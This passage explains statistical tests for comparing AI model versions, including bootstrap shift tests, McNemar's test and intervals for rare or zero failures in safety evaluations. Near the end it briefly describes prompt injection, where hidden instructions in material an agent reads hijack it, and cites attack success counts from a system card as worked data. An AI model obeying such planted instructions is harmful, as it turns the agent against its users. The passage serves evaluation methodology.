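The proof that the two forms of the shift test are identical requires d to be an average of item differences. F1, BLEU and ratios such as the share of harmful answers among the prompts a model did not refuse are not such averages. An item contributes a hit, a miss or a false alarm to F1, and subtracting 0.06 from a false alarm is meaningless. For these metrics, the analyst has to resample the raw data, recompute the metric and shift the result. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept this fast by recording a few counts for each sentence, such as the number of correct answers, and resampling the counts instead of rerunning the metric's software.

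For these metrics, the average of the d* values can also differ from d. A classifier with 10 hits and 10 errors has an F1 of 0.667, but F1 averages about 0.659 across resamples, because losing a few hits lowers F1 more than gaining the same number raises it. Biases like this partly cancel in a comparison of two versions.

If m is the average of the d* values, an analyst can subtract either d or m:

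| Subtract | Count resamples with | Centre of the null distribution |
|---|---|---|
| d | d* ≥ 2d | m − d |
| m | d* ≥ d + m | 0 |

The 2d rule gives the larger p-value when m is above d and the smaller one when m is below d. In a footnote that appears in O'Connor's lecture slides *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)* (2018), Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues list the assumption that m equals d as one source of error in their test and say that a correction is possible for badly behaved metrics. Subtracting m is the simplest correction. It makes sense for two versions of one model, because versions with the same mix of hits and errors would have equal biases, which would cancel. The choice matters mainly when few items count towards the metric, since the bias shrinks faster than the standard error as the test set grows.

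The 2d rule seems to work fairly well for F1. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues treated a collection of 24,000 sentences as the whole population and compared many pairs of parsers, programs that analyse sentence structure, on test sets of 1,600 sentences. Of the 942 tests with a p-value between 0.04 and 0.06, 92% favoured the parser that was better on the whole collection. This is not a Type I error rate, because the parsers really differed. The agreement disappeared when the test sentences came from a different population. Among pairs with p-values near 0.05 on newspaper text, the parser that scored higher there was also better on the 24,000-sentence collection only 48% of the time.

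With sign flips, the analyst doesn't have to decide what to subtract. The analyst randomly swaps the two versions' complete outputs on individual items and recomputes the difference in the metric, which gives a distribution symmetric about zero for any metric. Zmigrod and colleagues extend their exact algorithm to F1. But the test assumes exchangeability, which is a demanding condition here. Suppose a test set contains 20 harmful prompts. The old version of a safety classifier flags 10 of them and raises no false alarms, while the new one flags 15 but raises 10 false alarms. Both have an F1 of 0.667, but random swaps mix their outputs into sets that resemble neither version's behavior.

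Swapping also requires both sets of scores to be on the same scale. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared how well automatic metrics for summaries correlate with human judgements. They standardized each metric's scores before swapping, since one metric might run from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100. Two versions of a model are normally scored on the same scale because they have the same grader, but the problem would arise if the developer changed the grader between releases.

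### When centring is not enough

Shifting corrects the centre of the distribution and leaves everything else alone. Hall and Wilson give an example in which that is not enough. Their data cover 27 cancer patients, 9 of whom went into remission, and include a measure of cell activity for each. A logistic model relates the probability of remission, p, to the activity measure, x:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + θx

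The null hypothesis is θ = 0, which means activity is unrelated to remission. The test statistic, L, is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the model fits when θ is free to differ from zero. L can't be negative, and a large value is evidence against the null hypothesis. For these patients, L = 8.3.

Hall and Wilson resampled the patients and centred the results by computing L* − L. The 5% point of this distribution was 13.1, well above 8.3, and even the 10% point was higher, at 9.6. The centred test therefore gave very little evidence of a relationship. In a more refined analysis, which they confirmed by simulation, the effect was significant beyond the 1% level.

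The problem is the spread of the distribution. Under the null hypothesis, L behaves approximately like Z², the square of a standard normal value, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The resamples come from data with a strong relationship, so L* behaves more like (2.88 + Z)², where 2.88 is the square root of 8.3. Expanding the square and subtracting L gives

L* − L ≈ 5.76 Z + Z²

Centring removes the constant, 8.3, but leaves 5.76 Z, a large source of variation that would not exist if the null hypothesis were true. This approximation puts the 5% point at 12.2, close to the 13.1 that Hall and Wilson found. It also implies that L would have to reach about 16, rather than 3.84, for the centred test to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

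Centring also failed in their comparison of two models of heart disease deaths. The 5% point after centring was 15.1, well above the observed difference of 9.68.

The same problem can arise in model evaluations that measure change as a distance, such as a squared gap or a total shift across several categories of behaviour. Distances cannot be negative, and they usually vary more from sample to sample when the true distance is large. If the distance comes from a signed difference, the analyst can centre the difference before squaring it. Otherwise, the analyst has to draw the resamples from data that satisfy the null hypothesis. For the cancer patients, that would mean giving everyone the same one-in-three chance of remission, generating new outcomes and recomputing L each time.

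## When the two approaches agree and when they differ

When the score is an average, the below-zero count and the shift test can use the same resampled differences d*, which centre on the observed difference d. The below-zero count uses the share of d* values at or below zero, and the shift test uses the share at or above 2d. Both cutoffs are the same distance from d, so the p-values are equal if the distribution of d* is symmetric.

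In the running example, the lower tail holds 0.026 of the resamples and the upper tail 0.027. The ÚFAL reading notes say the two tails are equal if the d* values average d and their distribution is symmetric around it. The first condition holds whenever d is an average of item differences. The second becomes approximately true as the number of items grows, but with graded scores this can take thousands of items.

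A two-sided shift test counts both tails, so its p-value of 0.053 is the sum of these two values.

*Bootstrapping not under the null?* (Derumigny, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general agreement for two-sided tests on large samples. Its rule is to subtract from each resampled statistic the value of that statistic in the distribution that supplied the resample. The test should therefore use d* − d when resampling the original data, and subtract nothing when resampling data that already satisfy the null hypothesis. If the null data have the right spread, both tests have the correct Type I error rate and the same power against small differences.

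Mixing the two procedures does not work. One mistake is to resample the original data without subtracting d from the resampled differences, as in Hall and Wilson's uncentred test. Another is to remove d from the data and then subtract it again from each resampled difference, which centres the results on −d and puts about half of them at least as far from zero as d. Derumigny and colleagues show that with either mistake, the chance of detecting a real difference falls towards zero as the sample grows.

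### The confidence interval behind each test

Each one-sided test corresponds to one end of a confidence interval. For the test that counts bootstrap differences below zero, this is the percentile interval. *Standard and reference-based conditional mean imputation* (2021), a paper on clinical trials, defines its one-sided bootstrap p-value by inverting this interval. *RUBRIC* (2026), a machine-learning paper, uses the two-sided interval to decide which paired differences to mark with an arrow.

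The shift test corresponds to a different interval. Suppose that 95% of the d* − d values lie between a and b. If the error in d has the same distribution, then d minus the true difference also lies between a and b about 95% of the time. Rearranging gives an interval for the true difference from d − b to d − a. In terms of the percentiles of d*, this is

(2d − upper percentile, 2d − lower percentile)

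The basic interval, also called the reverse percentile interval, reflects the percentile interval around the observed difference d. Its lower end is above zero exactly when the upper percentile is below 2d, which is when the shift test rejects the null hypothesis. The two intervals are identical when the resampled distribution is symmetric around d.

Hesterberg gives an example in which the two approaches disagree. A set of telephone repair times has a mean of 16.5, and a few very long repairs skew the resampled means to the right. The percentile interval runs from 10.1 to 25.4 and the basic interval from 7.6 to 22.9. The basic interval would reject a null hypothesis that the true mean is 24, but the percentile interval would not. For a null value of 9, only the percentile interval would reject.

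Neither the percentile interval nor the basic interval is guaranteed to be right in every case. *Test for Incremental Value of New Biomarkers Based on OR Rules* (2018) notes that a test based on the one-sided percentile interval requires the estimator's distribution to be symmetric. The basic interval requires the errors to have the same distribution whatever the true value is. Skewed scores violate both conditions.

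### A small gain on most items and a large loss on a few

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is zero for a symmetric distribution, positive when the long tail is on the high side and negative when it is on the low side. For an item difference D with mean μ and standard deviation σ, skewness is the average of (D − μ)³ divided by σ³. When the true difference is zero, item differences can be skewed for graded scores but not for yes/no scores.

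Suppose an evaluation grades answers to 100 items from 0 to 1. The new version scores 0.1 higher than the old one on 85 items and 0.35 lower on the other 15. The observed mean difference is 0.0325, about two standard errors above zero, and the per-item differences have a skewness of about −2.

If gains and losses can only have these two sizes, an exact p-value is available. A true difference of zero would require losses on 22.2% of items, since 0.1/0.45 = 0.222. The probability of 15 or fewer losses in 100 items would then be 0.048. The resampling tests give:

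| Test | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Shift test | 0.012 |
| Below-zero count | 0.022 |
| Sign-flip test | 0.025 |
| Studentized test | 0.055 |
| Exact calculation | 0.048 |

The studentized test divides the observed difference d by its standard error, does the same with d* − d in every resample, and compares the observed ratio with the resampled ones. It comes closest to the exact answer. The shift test makes the evidence look four times as strong as it is, and the below-zero count makes it look about twice as strong.

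The number of losses in a resample varies around 15. The resampled difference d* is zero or below when there are 23 or more losses, and at least 2d when there are 7 or fewer. Getting 23 or more is somewhat more likely than getting 7 or fewer because the distribution of losses has a longer tail on the high side, so the below-zero count is larger than the shift test's p-value.

Hesterberg advises against subtracting the mean from skewed data. He prefers bootstrap tilting, which keeps the observed values but resamples them with unequal probabilities, chosen so that the weighted mean of the values satisfies the null hypothesis. In this example, tilting raises the combined probability of the 15 losses from 15% to 22.2%, so it gives the same p-value as the exact calculation.

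### The size of the error

An approximation known as an Edgeworth expansion shows how skewness affects each test. Let k be the skewness of the item differences, n the number of items and z the observed difference in standard errors. Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and φ is its density. Hesterberg gives this approximation for a standardized average:

P(standardized average ≤ z) ≈ Φ(z) − k(z² − 1)φ(z) / (6√n)

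The shift test's p-value is the upper tail of this distribution, beyond z, and the below-zero count is the lower tail, beyond −z. Since z² is the same for both, skewness adds to one tail what it takes from the other:

- Shift test: 1 − Φ(z) + k(z² − 1)φ(z) / (6√n)
- Below-zero count: 1 − Φ(z) − k(z² − 1)φ(z) / (6√n)

The studentized test has a different correction:

- Studentized test: 1 − Φ(z) − k(2z² + 1)φ(z) / (6√n)

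This follows from Hesterberg's expansion for the t statistic, the average divided by its estimated standard error. Hall published a formula with the same skewness term in 1988, and Owen restates it in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals* (2025). *A Sheet of Maple to Compute Second-Order Edgeworth Expansions* (2018) also restates the formula and derives it by computer algebra.

With 100 items and z = 2, the normal curve gives a one-sided p-value of 0.023. The three tests give approximately:

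| Skewness of the item differences | Shift test | Below-zero count | Studentized test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 (large gains on a few items) | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| k = −2 (large losses on a few items) | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.039 |

These values differ somewhat from those in the worked example because the formulas assume a smooth distribution, not one with only two possible values.

The shift test and the below-zero count both overstate the significance of the new version's gain when k = −2 and understate it when k = 2. The shift test has the larger error in both cases. The below-zero count adjusts the normal p-value in the right direction, but only by about a third of the correct amount, while the shift test adjusts it by the same amount in the wrong direction.

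The same formulas give approximate Type I error rates. Suppose the true difference is zero, the skewness is −2, and an analyst runs one-sided tests at the 5% level on 100 items. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the new version is better in about 7.8% of shift tests and about 6.6% of below-zero counts. With a skewness of 2, the rates would be about 2.2% and 3.4%.

The direction of the error matters for safety evaluations. Suppose an update improves most answers slightly and makes a few much worse. If the new version scores higher overall, both tests overstate the evidence that it is better. If the few bad answers put the old version ahead, the analyst subtracts the new scores from the old ones, which reverses the sign of the skewness, and both tests understate the evidence that the update is a regression.

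An analyst can compare the p-values from the shift test and the below-zero count, which use the same resamples, as a rough check for the effect of skewness. If they are nearly equal, skewness is probably having little effect. If they differ, the below-zero p-value is likely to lie between the shift-test p-value and the studentized one. Near z = 2, it is about halfway between them.

### Why the shift test moves the wrong way

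The shift test's error comes from having to estimate the standard error. The test imposes the null hypothesis and keeps the shape of the data, and its formula would be correct if the analyst knew the true standard error. But the resamples take their spread from the data, and when scores are skewed, the same chance events affect both that spread and the observed difference.

In the earlier example of an update with a few large losses, a test set that happens to include fewer of them than usual will give an observed difference that is too high. It will also give a standard error that is too small, because the large losses account for most of the variance. The difference will therefore be many apparent standard errors above zero even if the true difference is zero. Hesterberg notes that the t statistic is twice as skewed as the average, in the opposite direction. The studentized test allows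 for this by recalculating the standard error in each resample, which reproduces the link between errors in the difference and errors in the standard error.

DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, use a known distribution to show that the share of resamples beyond the null value usually differs from the p-value. Their example is equivalent to averaging ten response times from an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. The observed average is 1 and the null value is 1.5. In resamples from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, 7.0% of averages are at or above 1.5, which corresponds to the below-zero count, and 3.2% are at or below 0.5, which corresponds to the shift test. The p-value is 13.7%, the probability of an average of 1 or less if the true mean were 1.5. Both tests overstate the evidence because averages vary more when the true mean is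 1.5 than when it is 1.

The skewness terms shrink with the square root of the number of items, so halving them takes four times as many items. For an exponential population, which has a skewness of 2, Hesterberg estimated how large a sample each 95% interval needs before its error rate on each side is within 10% of the intended 2.5%:

| Interval | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Studentized bootstrap (bootstrap t) | 101 |
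| Percentile (below-zero count) | 2,383 |
| Ordinary t | 4,815 |
| Basic (shift test) | More than 8,000 |

Many evaluations have far fewer than 2,000 items, but their item differences may be much less skewed. In the running example, the skewness is about 0.4, and the formulas predict a gap of only about 0.001 between the two tests, which matches the observed gap.

A two-sided test can hide the problem. In the table for n = 100, the shift test's p-value and the below-zero count add up to about 0.045 whether the skewness is 2 or −2, because the corrections cancel. Owen's formula for the ordinary t interval shows a similar effect. With 100 draws from an exponential population, the interval covers the true mean about 94.1% of the time, close to the intended 95%, but the misses are heavily concentrated on one side. Hesterberg objects to treating such errors as if they cancelled, since researchers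 almost always report the direction of a significant difference. When the test compares a model with its update, these errors can produce too many false improvements and too few detected regressions, which do not offset each other.

### Real scores, and the case for the shift test

Real scores from AI systems can be very skewed. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared confidence intervals using results from 19 models on each of 12 tasks outlining structures in medical images, and from another 19 models on each of 12 image-classification tasks. They fitted a distribution to each set of results, treated it as the truth, drew thousands of samples from it and checked how often each interval contained the true value. They tested three bootstrap intervals, including the basic and percentile intervals, and the basic interval most often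 had the worst coverage.

That result supports the theory, but it concerns the scores of single models. Subtracting one version's scores from another's removes much of the skewness if both versions do badly on the same few items. The skewness of the item differences is what matters for a paired test, and an analyst can calculate it directly.

Resamples can also be lopsided because the metric is biased, which can happen with metrics that are not averages. The shift test may then be the better of the two. Suppose a metric overstates the difference by 0.2 standard errors on average, and the observed difference is 2 standard errors. Correcting for the bias gives a one-sided p-value of 0.036. The shift test gives the same value, because the resampled differences exceed d by the same 0.2 standard errors on average. The below-zero count gives 0.014, because the centre of the resampled differences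 includes the bias twice, once from the original data and once from resampling.

Hesterberg warns that the shape of the resampled distribution does not show whether bias or skewness caused it. André and colleagues found that the basic interval performed best in one setting, where average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, was calculated for each class and then averaged. Bias could explain this exception. A plain average has no such bias, so the below-zero count is the safer approach when the scores are skewed.

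### The dispute in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation argued over these tests after Koehn's paired bootstrap became popular. In *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, Riezler and Maxwell (2005) compared a shift test with approximate randomization, another name for the sign-flip test. Following a textbook by Noreen, they worried that a bootstrap test could reject the null hypothesis only because the resampled distribution had the wrong shape.

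They built six variants of a translation system that were meant to be equally good. The variants used slightly different sets of redundant features to choose among candidate translations. Riezler and Maxwell compared the first variant with each of the others on 2,000 sentences, using the NIST metric, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to rarer word sequences. The last column below doubles their bootstrap p-values:

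| Variants compared | Difference in NIST score | Approximate randomization | Bootstrap | Bootstrap, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

The bootstrap p-values were about half as large as those from approximate randomization in every comparison. Riezler and Maxwell used a significance level of 0.015 to allow for making five comparisons. At that level, three differences were significant under the bootstrap and none under approximate randomization. They concluded that the bootstrap was more prone to Type I errors and recommended approximate randomization.

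Graham and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the published algorithms. The approximate randomization algorithm took the absolute value of each shuffled difference, so it counted extreme results in both directions, as a two-sided test does. The bootstrap algorithm took absolute values before subtracting their mean, which in effect made it a one-sided test. Doubling the bootstrap p-values almost eliminates the gap and makes the bootstrap the more conservative test in two of the five comparisons.

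Graham and colleagues left open whether the published algorithm matched the code used in the experiment. The p-values are strong evidence that it did. Skewness is an unlikely alternative explanation, because for an average over 2,000 sentences with a skewness of 2 or −2, it would change the shift test's p-value by only about 0.001 at z = 2. This estimate is rough, since the NIST metric is not an average of sentence scores, but the observed gaps were much larger, between 0.012 and 0.040.

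The experiment was also too small to measure a Type I error rate, since it had only five p-values, all from comparisons with the same variant on the same sentences. Riezler and Maxwell assumed that the variants were equally good, but approximate randomization, the test they recommended, also gave p-values of 0.05 or less in four of the five comparisons. If the assumption was right, those four results were Type I errors too. If it was wrong, the bootstrap's significant results were not necessarily errors.

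Graham and colleagues then compared three tests on systems from WMT 2012, a machine-translation competition: Koehn's below-zero count, a one-sided shift test and one-sided approximate randomization. For one pair of systems with a small but significant difference in BLEU, the tests produced 13, 14 and 11 extreme resamples or shuffles. For another pair, with no significant difference on the METEOR metric, they produced 269, 275 and 260. These differences are within the random variation of the simulations, since a count of 13 has a standard deviation of about 3.6.

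To check the tests' results, they collected more than 140,000 crowdworker ratings of how accurate and fluent the translations were, and treated significant differences in these ratings as the correct answers. At the 5% level, all three tests gave the same results on every metric. With BLEU, these results matched the human ratings for 53 of 66 pairs of Spanish-to-English systems (80%) and 34 of 55 pairs of English-to-Spanish systems (62%). At the 0.1% level, the number of correct results differed by at most two between tests.

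These results are good evidence that the choice among the three tests rarely mattered for systems like these. They are much weaker evidence about Type I error, because a test can disagree with human ratings without making a statistical mistake. If one system has a higher BLEU score across the population of sentences but people find the two equally good, a significant result is correct about BLEU but counts as wrong when compared with the ratings. The human comparisons can also miss real differences, so a non-significant difference in ratings does not establish that two systems are equal. The three tests could also agree with one another while sharing the same excess of false positives.

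Measuring the Type I error rate requires many test sets on which the true difference in the metric is known to be zero. One way to get them is to compare a model with itself. But two sets of answers sampled from the same model are exchangeable, so their item differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, and this check can't detect errors caused by skewness. To detect those errors, a simulation can draw test sets from a skewed distribution of item differences with a mean of exactly zero.

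## Yes/no scores and rare failures

When each item is scored yes or no, as for accuracy, refusal rates and failure rates, the difference between two models on an item is −1, 0 or +1. The distribution of these differences can have a mean of zero only if +1 and −1 are equally likely, which makes it symmetric.

The observed differences can still be lopsided. If s is the share of discordant items and d the observed difference, the skewness of the item differences is

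d(1 − 3s + 2d²) / (s − d²)^(3/2)

The skewness is zero when d is zero, because d multiplies the whole numerator. It is about 0.4 in the running example, but it can reach 10 when an update introduces a few failures and fixes none. The resamples also have this skewness, although a population in which the null hypothesis was true would not.

### From sign flips to McNemar's test

Let b be the number of items on which only the new version scores 1, c the number on which only the old version does, and m = b + c the number of discordant items. Sign flips leave the other items at zero. If W of the discordant items favour the new version after the flips, the average difference is (2W − m)/n. The observed difference is (2b − m)/n, so a flipped average is at least as large as d exactly when W is at least b. W is the number of heads in m fair coin tosses, which gives the one-sided p-value

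p = Σ C(m, w) / 2^m, summed over w from b to m

For yes/no scores, the sign-flip test is the same as the exact form of McNemar's 1947 test, as Kotawala notes.

The test is exact because a discordant item is equally likely to favour either version when the true difference is zero. If the items are independent, b follows the coin-toss distribution for any m, so the Type I error rate can't exceed the chosen level, even with ten items. Items on which the versions agree don't affect the p-value, so five failures against none give the same p-value with 500 prompts as with 50,000.

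There is also a large-sample form of the test, which uses the normal curve:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The formula comes from computing the standard error under the null hypothesis. The variance of the item differences is s − d². Under the null hypothesis d is zero, so the variance is s, and dividing the observed d by √(s/n) gives z. In the running example, z is 12/√36 = 2.00, slightly less than the 2.02 from the ordinary standard error.

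### Five failures against none

Suppose a developer runs 500 safety prompts on two versions of a model. The old version never fails and the new one fails on 5. If a failure scores 1, then d = 0.01, and a positive difference means the new version fails more often.

A resample has d* = 0 when it misses all five failing prompts. Each draw misses them with probability 0.99, so the share of such resamples is 0.99^500, or about 0.007. No resample can fall below zero, because the data contain no prompt on which only the old version failed. The count of resamples at or below zero therefore consists entirely of ties, and it would be 0 if the analyst left them out.

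For the shift test, d* has to reach 0.02, which requires drawing at least ten failures and happens in about 3.1% of resamples. The sign-flip test needs all five coins to land heads, so its one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, and its two-sided p-value is 0.0625. A model fitted under the null would give each version a 0.5% chance of failing alone, and a difference of 0.01 or more would then occur in 2.2% of simulated data sets.

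The one-sided p-values for this case and the running example, with and without ties, are:

| Test | 5 against 0, with ties | 5 against 0, without ties | 24 against 12, with ties | 24 against 12, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below-zero count | 0.007 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Shift test | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| Model fitted under the null | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Sign-flip test (exact McNemar) | 0.031 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.014 |

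All four tests give p-values of about 0.03 with 36 discordant items when they count ties. With only five discordant items, the below-zero count is less than a quarter of the exact p-value.

Leaving out ties is a much more serious error when failures are rare. If the new version fails once and the old version never fails, no resampled difference is below zero, so a test that counts only differences below zero would declare a regression at any significance level. If both versions have the same low failure rate, averaging 0.7 failures per test set, the new version will have at least one failure and the old one none in about 25% of test sets.

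Published results can differ by a single failure. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report that accompanies the model, includes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In 110 browser scenarios with the strongest safeguards on, attacks succeeded in one scenario against the earlier Fable 5 and in none against Fable 5.1. The exact one-sided p-value for an improvement is 0.5. The below-zero count, as a share of bootstrap resamples, is 0.37 if ties are included and 0 if they are not.

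The p-values for other numbers of failures show how the tests diverge. If the new version fails on k prompts and the old one on none, the below-zero count is (1 − k/n)^n, which is close to e^(−k), while the exact p-value is 2^(−k). With 500 prompts, the one-sided p-values are:

| Failures of the new version (old version: 0) | Below-zero count | Shift test | Exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
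| 4 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.016 |

At the 5% level, three failures are enough to declare a regression using the below-zero count, while the exact test requires five. The shift test matches the exact test at five failures largely by coincidence. Its skewed upper tail raises the p-value, but it also gives less weight to ties because the resampled number of failures changes in steps of one, whereas each sign flip changes the net number of failures by two.

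### How much of the gap is the exact test's fault?

The exact test treats the number of discordant items as fixed and uses only how they split between the versions. This keeps the Type I error rate from exceeding the chosen level, but it also makes the test conservative, with fewer false positives than that level allows. When test sets average only two or three discordant items, most of them cannot give a significant result, however those items split.

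Another calculation lets the number of failures vary. It assumes that both versions have the same true failure rate and gives the probability that the new one fails at least five times in 500 prompts while the old one never fails. A higher failure rate makes five or more failures more likely but zero failures less likely, so this probability peaks, at about 0.9%, when each version averages nearly three failures. Including comparable outcomes, such as nine failures against one, would raise it slightly. By this standard, the below-zero count of 0.007 is somewhat too small, but it overstates the evidence less than a comparison with the exact p-value of 0.031 would imply.

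The same holds for error rates. Suppose the versions have equal failure rates and a test set of 500 independent prompts contains 3 to 12 discordant ones on average. Enumerating the possible outcomes shows that a one-sided below-zero count at the 5% level, with ties included, wrongly reports a regression in roughly 4% to 5% of test sets. Its conclusions at that level are defensible, even though its p-values are well below the exact ones.

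*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) measured how conservative the exact test is by enumerating every possible outcome in 9,595 scenarios, with 10 to 100 pairs and success rates from 0 to 100%. At the 5% level, the exact test's Type I error rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The large-sample test's rate averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The averages are probably lower than in typical studies, because many of the scenarios have success rates close to 0 or 100%. That makes the averages more relevant to rare failures, though not to test sets of several hundred prompts.

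Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of results exactly as extreme as the observed one. Its false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario they tested, although this isn't guaranteed in general. The exact test is still appropriate when a developer needs a guaranteed limit on false alarms, although Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting it at all. The mid-p test is the better choice for a developer who mainly fears missing a regression.

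The two-sided mid-p value is 0.031 for five failures against none and 0.047 for the running example. The exact test gives 0.0625 and 0.065. Both tests are reasonable, but the results are significant at the 5% level only under the mid-p test. A sixth failure against none would have lowered the exact two-sided p-value to 0.031, so testing more prompts would do more to resolve the question than debating which test to use.

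The disagreement can persist in large samples. In the HellaSwag comparison where the large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054, one model alone was right on 295 items and the other alone on 249. The mid-p test also gave 0.049. The bootstrap's 95% interval contained zero, so, like the exact test, it did not show a significant difference at the 5% level.

### What the calibration results cover

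Kotawala's simulations of the percentile-interval bootstrap on 500 items also covered four forms of McNemar's test. They used five combinations of accuracy (50%, 70% or 90%) and correlation between the models, with 1,500 simulated test sets for each combination.

| Test | Largest gap from a 5% Type I error rate (percentage points) | Median power when the target was 80% |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar, large-sample | 0.9 | 79% |
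| McNemar, exact | 1.1 | 76% |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.8 | 79% |
| McNemar, continuity-corrected | 1.1 | 76% |
| Paired bootstrap | 0.9 | 79% |

The continuity-corrected test reduces the difference between b and c by one before using the normal curve, so that it approximates the exact test, and it loses power in the same way. The simulated error rates have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so part of each gap in the table may be noise.

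These results support the bootstrap for ordinary accuracy scores on several hundred items, but not for rare failures. Even a model with 90% accuracy fails on about 50 of the 500 items, ten times as many as the new version in the safety example.

Failures can also be rare when there are many attempts. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios that required an agent to operate a computer. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5, both with extended reasoning on. Anthropic called the results comparable because the difference was "not distinguishable from noise at these low absolute rates."

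That judgement is sound. If the attempts were independent, each of the seven successes would be equally likely to come from either model under the null hypothesis, and a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur 45% of the time. All five successes against Opus 5 came from one scenario, so the attempts were not really independent, and the evidence is even weaker.

### No failures in either version

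With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 in the 110 browser scenarios. The difference between the models is zero on every scenario, so it is also zero in every resample. The bootstrap standard error is therefore 0 and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the developer knew that the two failure rates were exactly equal.

The p-value is less of a problem. With ties included, the below-zero count, the shift test and the sign-flip test all give a p-value of 1, which correctly indicates no evidence of a difference. The large-sample McNemar formula divides zero by zero, and Fagerland and colleagues set its p-value to 1 in that case. Readers may still mistake the absence of evidence for proof that the versions are equally safe.

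An exact interval avoids the false certainty. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 2.7% for 110 scenarios and 0.6% for 500 prompts, close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk dates to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

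Showing that a failure is very rare takes many trials. For a detector of AI-written text, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives that at least 2,995 independent trials without a single false alarm are needed to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000. The analyst must also fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good enough requires a method designed for repeated checks.

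Exact intervals are of little use for setting a lower limit on the rate of rare failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied them to the rate of harmful model outputs, and the lower limit was zero when a sample contained no harmful outputs.

The same approach works for the difference between two versions. The true difference in failure rates can't be larger than the share of items on which the versions disagree. After n independent comparisons with no disagreement, the upper end of the exact two-sided 95% interval for that share is

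1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With 500 prompts this is 0.74%, so the true difference could be as large as 0.74 percentage points in either direction. The formula also applies when both versions fail on exactly the same prompts, where the bootstrap interval again has zero width.

### Imposing a failure rate

Imposing the null hypothesis does not by itself solve the problem of zero failures. If the two versions are constrained to have the same failure rate and that rate is estimated from the data, the estimate is 0, and every simulated data set again contains only zeros. The simulation becomes informative when the null hypothesis specifies a failure rate above zero. For example, if the new version failed on 1% of prompts, only 0.7% of simulated test sets of 500 prompts would contain no failures, so the real result would be strong evidence against a rate that high. The rate at which 5% of simulated test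 sets contain no failures is 0.6%, which is the exact upper limit.

*On the Consistency of Bootstrap Testing for a Parameter on the Boundary* (Cavaliere, Nielsen and Rahbek, 2016) studies a related problem in econometrics, testing whether a quantity that cannot be negative is zero. The ordinary bootstrap of a likelihood ratio, which generates data using the estimated value, gives the wrong null distribution even in large samples. Generating the data with the value set to zero gives the right one. The proofs cover an average that cannot be negative and a model of changing volatility. Failure rates are only loosely analogous, because a single failure disproves the hypothesis that the rate is exactly zero.

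### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian interval also remains wide when no failures occur, because it combines the data with a prior. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a uniform prior over rates from 0 to 100%. After k failures in n items, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and standard software can calculate its percentiles. For no failures in 500 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.73%.

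The same method can compare two versions. With separate uniform priors, five failures for the new version and none for the old give a 98.5% probability that the new version has the higher failure rate. The remaining 1.5% is close to the one-sided mid-p value of 1.6%. This calculation ignores the pairing, but that has little effect here because the versions never failed on the same prompt.

Bowyer and colleagues tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and simulated 200 data sets of each size for every accuracy. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval based on the normal curve contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time, even with 10,000 resamples, because more resamples cannot add outcomes that are missing from the data.

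The two methods that performed well were the Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, a formula for yes/no scores that does not shrink to zero width when the answers are all right or all wrong. With no failures in 500 prompts, the upper end of the Wilson interval is a failure rate of 0.76%. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals too wide for routine use, and Fagerland and colleagues make a similar objection to the exact McNemar test.

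For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues simulated two models whose answers were usually positively correlated. The normal-curve and bootstrap intervals again contained the true difference too rarely in small samples. A Bayesian model that included the correlation did better and gave narrower intervals than one that ignored it.

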